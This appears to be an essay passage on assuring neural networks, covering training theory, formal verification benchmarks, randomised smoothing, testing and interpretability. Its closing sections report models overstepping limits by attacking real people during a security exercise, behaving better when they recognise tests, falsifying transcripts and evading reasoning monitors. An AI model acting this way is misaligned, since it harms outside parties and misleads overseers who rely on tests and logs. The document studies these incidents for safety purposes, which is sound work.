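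A similar result holds for part of logistic regression on the four students. If training also sets the boundary, the weights still grow forever, but the boundary converges to 2.5 hours, halfway between the closest students on either side. This is the boundary with the widest gap, which a hard-margin support vector machine also finds. Training therefore settles which students the model predicts will pass, though not their probabilities. Simon and colleagues cite related proofs for some neural networks.

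The bias can change when developers write the same model differently. Suppose they give the sensor model a second layer by making each weight a square, w₁ = a₁² and w₂ = a₂². Each step then multiplies a₁ and a₂ by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed. From a₁ = 0.02 and a₂ = 0.01, training with small steps ends at w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 0.4 and predicts 4.8. The original model, trained from the same starting weights of 0.0004 and 0.0001, predicts 3.00, although both models fit the records perfectly.

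Simon and colleagues explain that deeper networks without any non-linear steps tend to learn the strongest patterns in the data first, especially when the starting weights are small. At the edge of stability, a larger step size lowers the limit on sharpness, so a setting that developers often choose for speed also steers the network towards flatter solutions. Cohen and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't cover how this affects what the network learns.

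Knowing the implicit bias restores some of what the uniqueness theorem offered, because it lets us predict which solution training will reach. So far this is possible mainly for simple models. Even for those, the predicted solution isn't necessarily a good one. For example, the values 3, 4.8 and 10.5 are all wrong if only the first sensor matters.

### How far the theory reaches in large models

Most of the evidence on the edge of stability comes from small networks. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for it in language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. They took more than 3,000 snapshots from over 100 training runs. For each snapshot, they replaced the loss with an approximation that had fixed curvatures, corrected it for downward curvature, and simulated training with various step sizes. In one illustration,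 the simulation was stable at the actual step size but diverged at a step size 20% larger.

The actual step size was close to this limit in many snapshots but not all. The effect disappeared when each step used few training examples, or after developers had lowered the step size enough, as they usually do late in training. Models trained with a step size far above the useful range went well beyond the limit and ended with a higher loss.

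Cai and colleagues also found downward curvature throughout training, so these losses are not convex even close to the current weights. After the early phase, the strongest downward curvature was less than a tenth of the strongest upward curvature. Even that much makes the fixed-curvature approximation diverge at every step size, although the actual training remained stable.

Parts of the theory hold in larger models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that a measure of sharpness in the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo-2 7B fell early in training and then kept rising. But a developer who switches training algorithms can't assume that the old analysis still applies. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied language models of up to 1 billion parameters trained with a newer algorithm called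 Muon, and found the balance point at a different measure of curvature from the usual one.

The linear theory may be most useful for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model a little further on new data. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the linear approximation during fine-tuning. If this holds widely, it matters for the argument from retraining, because developers fine-tune large models far more often than they train them from scratch. Someone would still have to check the approximation for each model, whereas applying the theorem for linear regression requires only the inputs.

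For a model trained from scratch, the closest thing to an advance assurance is an empirical pattern called a scaling law. Within a family of networks, the loss on new text falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters, so they can forecast a large model's loss from small ones. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about a theory of deep learning, but they say the theory mostly aims to predict average behaviour accurately, not to guarantee the worst case. They also say that nobody can yet reliably derive the slope of a scaling law from the data and the network's design. Developers therefore have to measure the slope for a new kind of data by training models on it.

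## The case for proving what a model does on a given input

A theorem about training can cover models that nobody has trained yet, but a hospital that already has a model wants to know what that model will do with the next patient. Neural network verification aims to answer such questions with proofs about the trained network. Once training is over, the network is a fixed formula, and people can try to prove things about it however its weights were found, whether through convex or non-convex optimization.

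Verification also gives a precise meaning to algorithmic transparency of prediction. Belle and Papantonis require that a user can analyse the model mathematically, but this is a weak requirement because a neural network meets it near any single input. Verification covers a whole set of inputs. A user states a condition that the output must satisfy on that set, then either proves that the model always satisfies it or finds an input where it doesn't, without needing to know what any neuron stands for.

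### Writing a specification

A specification consists of a set of inputs X and a condition on the output. A model f meets it if f(x) satisfies the condition for every x in X. The exam model's limit of 0 to 100 marks was one example. Two kinds are especially common:

- Robustness: small changes to an input must not change its label. For a photograph of a stop sign, X contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the photograph's by at most ε, and "stop sign" must get the highest score on all of them.
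- Monotonicity: a risk score must not fall as a risk factor rises. For any two patients who are alike except that one has asthma, the predicted risk must be at least as high for the one with asthma.

Readers of the additive pneumonia model could see from a curve that it broke the asthma rule. A neural network has no such curve, but a proof that its output is monotonic in asthma would cover every combination of the other inputs. However, someone has to think of the rule first, and a team that had never considered asthma would not have specified it.

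Specifications for industrial models combine several kinds of rule. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate how long an aircraft part will last from its sensor readings. The company wants the estimate to be stable when readings change by 5 to 40%, to move in the right direction when certain readings shift, and to stay within an expected range for given input ranges.

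### Adversarial examples

Robustness became the standard specification because ordinary networks fail it badly. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small to see could make an image classifier give the wrong label. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published the best-known case a year later. A network labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after an invisible change.

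Goodfellow and colleagues explained this by the number of inputs. A typical colour image has 150,528 pixel values. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1, and a linear model computes a score by giving each a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the score by 0.00004. An attacker who changes every value by that much, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by 5.9. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.015. A network isn't linear, but it can be close enough to linear over short distances for the same thing to happen.

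Random testing therefore gives little assurance about the neighbourhood of an input. A tester can try thousands of noisy copies of the panda without finding an adversarial one. Searching with the network's gradient is far more effective. But even if that search finds nothing, a better one might, so only a proof can rule out every adversarial example in the set.

### Bounds on a small network

The simplest proofs calculate with ranges instead of numbers. Consider a network with two inputs and two neurons:

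h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.1

ReLU is a common choice for the fixed function in a neuron. It replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.2, 0.4], and the specification is that y must be positive.

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest at 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and largest at 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so h₁ lies in [0, 0.4].
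2. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies in [−0.4, 0], so h₂ is always 0.
3. Therefore y lies in [0.1, 0.5].

The output is positive for all the infinitely many inputs in the set, and the proof took about as much computation as running the network twice. Researchers call this method interval bound propagation.

The weakness of the interval method is that it doesn't track which ranges depend on the same input. For example, ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁) is always 0. If x₁ is in [0.4, 0.6], each term has the range [0.4, 0.6], but the method puts the difference in [0.4 − 0.6, 0.6 − 0.4] = [−0.2, 0.2] because it allows the first x₁ to be 0.4 while the second is 0.6. A deep network reuses its inputs in this way at every layer, so the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

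This problem arises even in the small network when the input set is slightly larger. Let x₁ range over [0.35, 0.65] and x₂ over [0.15, 0.45]. Then h₁ lies in [0, 0.5] and h₂ in [0, 0.1], so the method puts y in [−0.1, 0.6]. The true minimum of y is 0.1. The bound allows negative values because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, although no single input produces both.

Better methods keep track of the inputs by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. Over this set, h₁ is never less than (x₁ − x₂)/3, and h₂ is never more than (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)/6. Substituting both into the formula for y makes the x₁ terms cancel:

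y ≥ 0.267 − ⅔x₂

Since x₂ is at most 0.45, y is at least −0.033. This bound is closer to the true minimum than −0.1, but still too low to prove that y is positive. Any factor from 0 to 1 in the line for h₁, not just one third, would have given a valid bound. Verifiers search for the factor that gives the best bound.

### Complete verifiers

A complete verifier keeps going until it has either a proof or a counterexample. When the bounds are too loose, it divides the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. In the example it can split on whether the second neuron is active:

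- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, then h₂ = 0, so y is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, then x₁ must be at least 0.55, since x₂ is at most 0.45. Both neurons are active, and the network reduces to the linear formula y = 2.1 − x₁ − 3x₂. This is smallest when x₁ = 0.65 and x₂ = 0.45, where y = 0.1.

The two cases cover the whole set, so the output is always positive. If an input in either case had produced a negative output, the verifier would have returned that input as a counterexample.

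Every neuron that can be either active or inactive may double the number of cases to check. In practice, the bounds show that many neurons can only be in one of these states, so they need no split, and a good verifier chooses the splits that help most. The worst case is still hard, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a method that could verify every network quickly would also quickly solve many famous hard problems.

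For one benchmark in the 2026 competition, the designer turned 100 logic puzzles of a type called 3-SAT into neural networks, each of which has a counterexample exactly when its puzzle has a solution. Four verifiers solved all 100, which shows that an NP-complete problem can still have many instances that existing programs handle well.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Ladner and colleagues ran thirteen verifiers on the same questions in July 2026. Each question consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the main track had 3,373 of them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It proved 1,982 specifications and refuted 1,182, so it settled 94% of the questions. Its results on selected benchmarks were:

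| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

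The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved everything asked about it. This is partly because attention involves functions that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to enclose between straight lines. The questions also differed, since some of those about VGG16 concerned changes to a single pixel, whereas the transformer benchmark excluded every image that a simple method could already verify.

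The results list proofs by another verifier, ACT, for all 200 transformer questions. No other tool confirmed its proofs for the 77 questions that the winner left open, and ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Faulty proofs are hard to detect on the transformer benchmark because its designers had also removed images with known adversarial examples.

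A proof from a verifier is only as reliable as the verifier. On a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool that came fourth and one from the winner. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, came second and had none. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every result, which can change the answer very close to a boundary.

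An additional benchmark contained 50 monotonicity specifications for the aircraft collision avoidance networks, and four verifiers refuted all 50. Each refutation shows that a network's output changes in the wrong direction between at least one pair of inputs, but not how often this happens.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to sort small photographs into ten categories while keeping their bounds tight. One network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of all test images, α,β-CROWN proved that the label was correct and stayed the same when every pixel value changed by up to 2/255. For another 6.6%, it ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 had an accuracy of only 57.2%, and the proved share fell to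 35.5%. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of these images correctly but have almost no robustness to such changes.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network altogether. It builds a new classifier around the old one by adding random noise to an input many times, running the network on each noisy copy, and choosing the most frequent label. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how far someone can move the input without changing that choice. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, above one half, the safe distance is

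R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. It is 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5, the safe distances are 0.64 and 1.16.

The formula comes from the case of a flat boundary between two labels, which is the worst case because no other shape can make the winning label lose its lead over a shorter distance. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side of a flat boundary, the original input lies 1.28 standard deviations away from it. Moving the input that far toward the boundary puts it on the boundary, where the noisy copies split evenly.

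The method works on networks too large for other verifiers. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified the correct label for 49% of test images against any change within a distance of 0.5. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, so a change spread over many values must be small in each. If all 150,528 values change equally, a distance of 0.64 allows each to change by only 0.0017, less than half the smallest step in an image file.

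The guarantee also applies to the new classifier, not the original network, so the user has to run the network on many noisy copies of the input for every prediction, and the noise reduces accuracy. Because the developers estimate p from a sample, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, typically set at 1 in 1,000. The certificate still applies to one particular input, whereas statistical methods such as conformal prediction usually give guarantees that are averages over many inputs.

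### Language models

Text makes the set of inputs much harder to handle. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only observes a model's outputs may, in the worst case, have to try every input, because any input it skips could be the exception. To prove anything about all texts up to some length, the verifier has to use the model's structure and a compact description of the set of texts, such as a grammar.

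Many researchers replace the texts with a continuous set that surrounds them. In the competition's sentence-classification tasks, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network labels the list. The designers paraphrased a sentence in many ways, found the smallest box containing all the resulting lists, and asked whether the network labels every point in the box correctly. The winning verifier found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 specifications, but some of them may be points that no sentence produces. The proofs also don't cover the language model, which might put a new paraphrase outside the box.

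In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verifiers to language models one layer at a time, because the tools can't yet handle a whole model. They asked how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can differ from the layer it replaces when words in the input are swapped for synonyms. For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they could prove upper bounds on the difference, but the differences grew so large in later layers that the features there may not support a meaningful interpretation. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in the loss lowered the proved bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features for a sentence could be proved to stay among the strongest.

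### How understanding the parts shortens a proof

Proofs can test an explanation of a network, and the explanation can make those proofs shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running a model on all of them can prove its accuracy. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

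The researchers then worked out how the models do it. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, and copies what it attends to into the output. If the input is 19, 19, 19 and 20, the 20 gets about 53% of the attention and each 19 gets about 16%, so the model outputs 20.

Knowing this, they could skip most of the inputs. Suppose the input is 3, 9, 20 and 12. Because the head averages what it attends to, they could prove that the model gets this input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. These simpler inputs end in 12, have 20 as their largest number, and contain at most one other value, either 3 or 9. Far fewer inputs are this simple, and a shorter proof can treat many of them together by assuming the worst case for all numbers well below the largest.

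| Method of proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking the simpler inputs makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step makes the proof only 16 times shorter but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. The models stay the same throughout, so the drop is only in the accuracy that the researchers can guarantee without checking more cases.

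The averaging step in the last two rows addresses the same problem as in ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁). Suppose a proof needs the minimum of y + (z − y), where y lies between 0 and 10 and z is −0.1 or 0.1. The true minimum is −0.1, but minimising the two terms separately gives 0 + (−10.1) = −10.1, because the first minimum uses y = 0 and the second uses y = 10. The average of the second term over z is −y. Moving this average into the first term turns the two terms into 0 and z, and their separate minima add up to −0.1. To use this step well, a researcher needs to know which quantities in the network vary together, which is a form of mechanistic understanding.

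Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that matched the simplified description more closely. Compact proofs are therefore a stricter test of an explanation than checking whether a label seems plausible, because every gap in the explanation weakens the guarantee.

Larger networks have many small parts that no explanation covers. In normal use their effects mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination. If each layer can triple the existing error and add up to 0.1 of new error, the largest possible error after each of the first four layers is 0.1, 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

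Later work has not removed this obstacle. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtained better guarantees at the same proof length by using a more detailed explanation of another kind of toy network, according to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026). In both cases people had to devise the proof by hand. The 2026 paper presents a general method that starts from a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but describes several layers with one list of features. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gives useful bounds for a single MLP layer but none for the whole model.

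### Behaviour that nobody can specify

If verifiers could handle the largest language models, someone would still have to specify what to prove. It is easy to write a formula requiring that a stop sign's label stay fixed, but a chatbot's answer to a question about chest pain has to be accurate, understandable and suitably urgent, and no known formula separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Even robustness is hard to define for text. Ladner and Althoff found that swapping one word for a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases, but some of those changes may be harmless or even correct, since few synonyms mean exactly the same thing.

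The objection predates deep learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* quotes John Fox's 1993 warning that the soundness of formal methods can "only be as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions" of use. Fox added that all systems are open to some degree, because they work in surroundings that nobody can monitor completely. For example, a proof that the pneumonia model reproduced the recorded death rates would not have made it safe to use.

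Researchers who want AI systems with safety guarantees accept much of this and try to work around it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may set a limit on the probability of harm, so the world model can include uncertainty.

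Their first reply is that a safety specification can rule out particular harms without defining good behaviour. The competition has a small example, in which networks plan the output of power stations. The equations of electric power serve as the world model, and the specification limits how far a plan may exceed the safe load on a line or the allowed voltage, among other things. The winning verifier proved 62 of the 69 specifications and refuted 6. The specifications don't cover whether a plan is cheap or fair, but a grid operator who only wants to prevent overloads doesn't need them to.

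Another reply is to verify what a system produces instead of the system itself. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that a powerful AI could write a program together with a proof that the program is safe. Finding the proof may be very hard, but a short, well-understood program can check it, so nobody has to trust or understand the AI. If the proof fails, the operator rejects the program and keeps using a simpler one. This would avoid the limits on how large a network verifiers can handle, though the proof still needs a specification.

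Both replies are convincing where engineers already have good equations. Elsewhere, the world model becomes the hard part instead of the specification. In another of the competition's benchmarks, verifiers must determine whether a neural network keeps a small drone stable, and α,β-CROWN settled all 80 cases. But the drone in those proofs is a small neural network trained to imitate the physics of flight, and the proofs don't cover the difference between it and a real drone. For a chatbot, the world model would have to predict what people do after reading the chatbot's advice, and nobody has a model that does this accurately enough to support a proof.

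## The case for assurance without understanding the parts

No one has explained every part of a large language model, proved that its training reaches a good solution, or verified its answers to a wide range of questions. Companies, hospitals and governments still have to decide whether to use these models. Some researchers believe this decision doesn't require looking inside a model, because only its behaviour matters and people can test that from outside. Others look inside models only to answer particular questions, and no longer aim to explain every part.

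### Trusting a model by running it

In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that the ability to run a model at will is both. Shen treats a model as a tool that always gives the same output for the same input. Trusting it means expecting it to fulfil a contract, which specifies the data it will be used on, how to measure its behaviour on them, and which results count as success. A contract for the physics exam's early-warning system could require that, among next year's students, it flags at least 90% of those who fail.

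The argument for assurance without understanding the parts is that a contract refers only to what the model does, and anyone who can run the model on any data can measure that without seeing inside. Shen points out that doctors already rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

Shen compares models with software to show that seeing inside a model isn't enough. Programmers may trust a very simple program after reading it, but they test a complicated one even after reading it carefully. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users about some code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". Shen also cites the theorem that some programs' behaviour cannot be predicted without running them. This theorem doesn't apply to a neural network that computes its output in a fixed number of steps. Verifying such a network may take too long, but it is possible in principle.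 Shen claims only that many real problems require running the model, which is plausible. This requirement matters little in practice, since anyone who can inspect a model can almost always run it.

The argument for sufficiency is valid, but it assumes that somebody can measure success. Running a model doesn't show whether its output is right. In the pneumonia study, running the model could not have shown how patients with asthma would fare without intensive care. When the right data are missing, Shen says, people have to infer the model's behaviour from other evidence, and they can easily infer too much. Developers of early medical models, for example, tested them on one hospital's patients and wrongly concluded that they would work at another. Shen recommends working harder to define requirements that nobody can yet put into a formula, which is good advice but doesn't help someone who has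 to approve a chatbot today.

Shen concedes that testing can take "enormous effort" and that looking inside a model can save some of it, especially by revealing faults. When researchers found that one image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, they could conclude that it would probably miss the sauce when there was no spoon, without collecting photographs to test this. It is much harder to show that a model works well by looking inside it, because a model can use sensible inputs badly. Shen also cites experiments in which transparency led people to trust models too much and made them less able to correct the models' mistakes. This is a problem for Rudin's proposal, which depends on experts reading a model critically.

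### How much a clean record proves

If a model fails on a share p of the inputs it receives, the chance that it passes n random tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 1,000, the model has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. A tester who sees 3,000 passes and no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of tests, provided none fail. To show that the rate is below 1 in a million, the tester needs about 3 million passes in a row. A model with that limit that answers 100 million questions a day could still fail about 100 times a day.

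Random tests also tend to miss rare groups. If a model fails on every patient with a condition that affects 1 in 10,000 people, 3,000 random tests have a 74% chance of including no such patient. Searching for failures deliberately usually finds more of them, but as with adversarial examples, an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are none. These calculations also assume that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use, and nobody has such a sample for a model that people will use in new ways.

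### The comparison with people

Lipton's remark that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency supports the view that behaviour is enough for assurance. Patients can't inspect a doctor's neurons, prove anything about what medical school does to a brain, or work through a diagnosis one neuron at a time. The doctor can explain the diagnosis afterwards, but the explanation may leave out what led to it. If patients can reasonably trust doctors anyway, it seems inconsistent to demand more of a model.

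Models are easier to trust than people in one respect. A developer can run a model on the same patient's data a thousand times, changing one detail each time, whereas a doctor would remember the patient, and that could affect the doctor's later judgments.

In other respects, a good record is weaker evidence for trusting a model than for trusting a person. A doctor who recognises a disease in one patient will usually recognise it in a similar patient, but the classifier that recognised a panda failed after an invisible change to the photograph. Doctors also make different mistakes from one another, whereas a model repeats its mistakes at every hospital that uses it. Shen, who otherwise welcomes trust without explanations, warns against treating models like people, because trust between people depends partly on goodwill and integrity, which a tool doesn't have. The comparison therefore shows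 that trust doesn't always require transparency, but not that a model deserves as much trust as a person with the same test score.

### Reliability as a justification

Reliabilism is the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone who looks out of the window can know that it is raining without understanding how eyes work. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) draws on Alvin Goldman's 1979 version of this theory to develop computational reliabilism. On this account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable system produced it, meaning one whose outputs are true or scientifically valid most of the time.

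For example, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and it identified baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug. Defenders of transparency would justify this output by showing how the system arrived at it, perhaps with a graph that links the drug to proteins involved in infection. Durán would instead ask whether people had designed, coded and maintained the system in ways that make its outputs reliable. Durán calls the evidence for this "reliability indicators". They include the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practices around it, and the social processes through which people come to regard it as reliable.

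Durán therefore requires more than a good test score. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from people without convictions. Its AUC was 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. When they retrained it with shuffled labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, which suggests the original result wasn't due to overfitting. Durán still considers the network unreliable. Predictive accuracy doesn't establish scientific truth, since Ptolemy's model of the planets also made accurate predictions but was fundamentally wrong about how they move. Developers can also raise accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

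Durán adds that transparency might justify the network's verdict on a suspect by showing how the network reached it. This criticism is unfair, because most people would trust a verdict less if they learned that it depended on the curve of somebody's mouth, just as doctors distrusted the pneumonia model once they saw how it treated asthma.

Reliabilism also faces what philosophers call the generality problem, which is that the reliability of a process depends on which cases one counts. The early-warning system for the physics exam, for example, is reliable for the class as a whole but not for the failing students it is meant to catch. Someone has to choose the relevant group, on grounds other than the record itself, before the record can justify anything.

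### Models that recognise tests

Test results can mislead even when the tests cover the right situations, because a language model may behave differently when its input suggests that it is being tested. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

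In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which put eight models into 100 simulated exercises and recorded whether they tried to attack somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Three later Anthropic models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 1% or less.

This looks like a large improvement, but the later models were also much more likely to suggest that the exercise might be a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended and stay within their limits). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or test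 awareness explains the improvement.

Test scores can't settle how safe a model will be in real use. Suppose a model never misbehaves in cases it classifies as likely tests, and misbehaves in 10% of all other cases. If it classifies 90% of test exercises as likely tests but only 5% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 1% of the exercises and 9.5% of the real tasks. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time in both settings would get the same test score but be far safer in real use.

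A model that recognises a simulation can also look worse than it is, since attacking a simulated person harms nobody. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% it wrote that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even then, because Mythos 5 had also described its real target in July as simulated. Its reasons for this were poor, and every invalid one the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let it continue.

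Evaluators need to watch a model act, because its answers about what it would do may not match its behavior. The researchers replayed the July incident without internet access and added up to 16 clarifications to Mythos 5's notes, indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, the model increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person, but when allowed to continue the task, it went on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications.

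The results also show that one model's record is a poor guide to its successor's behavior. The rate of attempted attacks was 8% for Opus 4.8, 60% for the more capable Mythos 5, and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs reached a length limit before finishing. Still, developers who replace their models every few months can't rely on a long record.

Defenders of testing have a good reply to part of this. According to Shen, a model gives the same output for the same input, so a test that exactly matched a real situation would show what the model does there. On this view, the problem is unrealistic tests, and the institute is working on more realistic ones. But an agent's situation includes the systems it acts on, and the July test was realistic partly because the institute had deliberately left internet access on. A model can do more harm during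 a test that gives it more freedom to act on the real world.

Another option is to watch models in use, for example with a monitor that reads their written reasoning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses a different incident in July, in which AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later said its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running at the time.

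This reply is persuasive as long as the written reasoning is honest and complete. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as acceptable.

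### Looking inside for particular answers

Henry argues that a model that behaves differently when watched can defeat a test, but it is not obvious that it can defeat an inspection of its internal computation. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic had already used this idea on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing alignment tests found misbehaviour in 0% of cases, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. The team found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran.

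Finding such a direction doesn't require explaining the rest of the network. A common method is to average a model's activations over texts that suggest a test, then subtract the average over similar texts that don't. If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0).

With the direction subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The true rate may differ, because the change only partly suppressed the recognition and might have affected other behaviour too. But the result showed that the 0% score was misleading.

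Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) use this case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress by results on concrete tasks. Its main reasons are that a nearly complete explanation of a network still seems far out of reach, and that the field's useful results came from very incomplete understanding.

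Their work on sparse autoencoders also convinced them that they had been measuring the wrong thing. For much of 2024, they tried to reconstruct activations more accurately from fewer features, but they couldn't say what a smaller error meant for anyone who wanted to use the features. They learned more from concrete tasks. For example, they predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would work better on data unlike its training data, and they were mostly wrong.

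Nanda, Engels and colleagues don't want all ambitious work to stop, and they can't rule out that it will succeed. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, describes a stronger conclusion, that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. In a comment on the team's post, one critic objects that great discoveries rarely come from people who plan for impact, citing Newton and Darwin, who couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress is incremental. A company that has to decide this month whether to release a model can't wait for a theory, even if the critic is right about how science advances.

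Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, its priorities had shifted substantially towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives several reasons:

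- Developers need to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour.
- Written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what a model does. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
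- Investigators of incidents such as those of July want to know what led a model to act as it did.

The announcement came less than two months after Cammarata argued that most neurons can be described. The two positions are compatible, because an investigator might have accurate descriptions of many neurons and still not know why a model attacked a real person.

### What a partial inspection can miss

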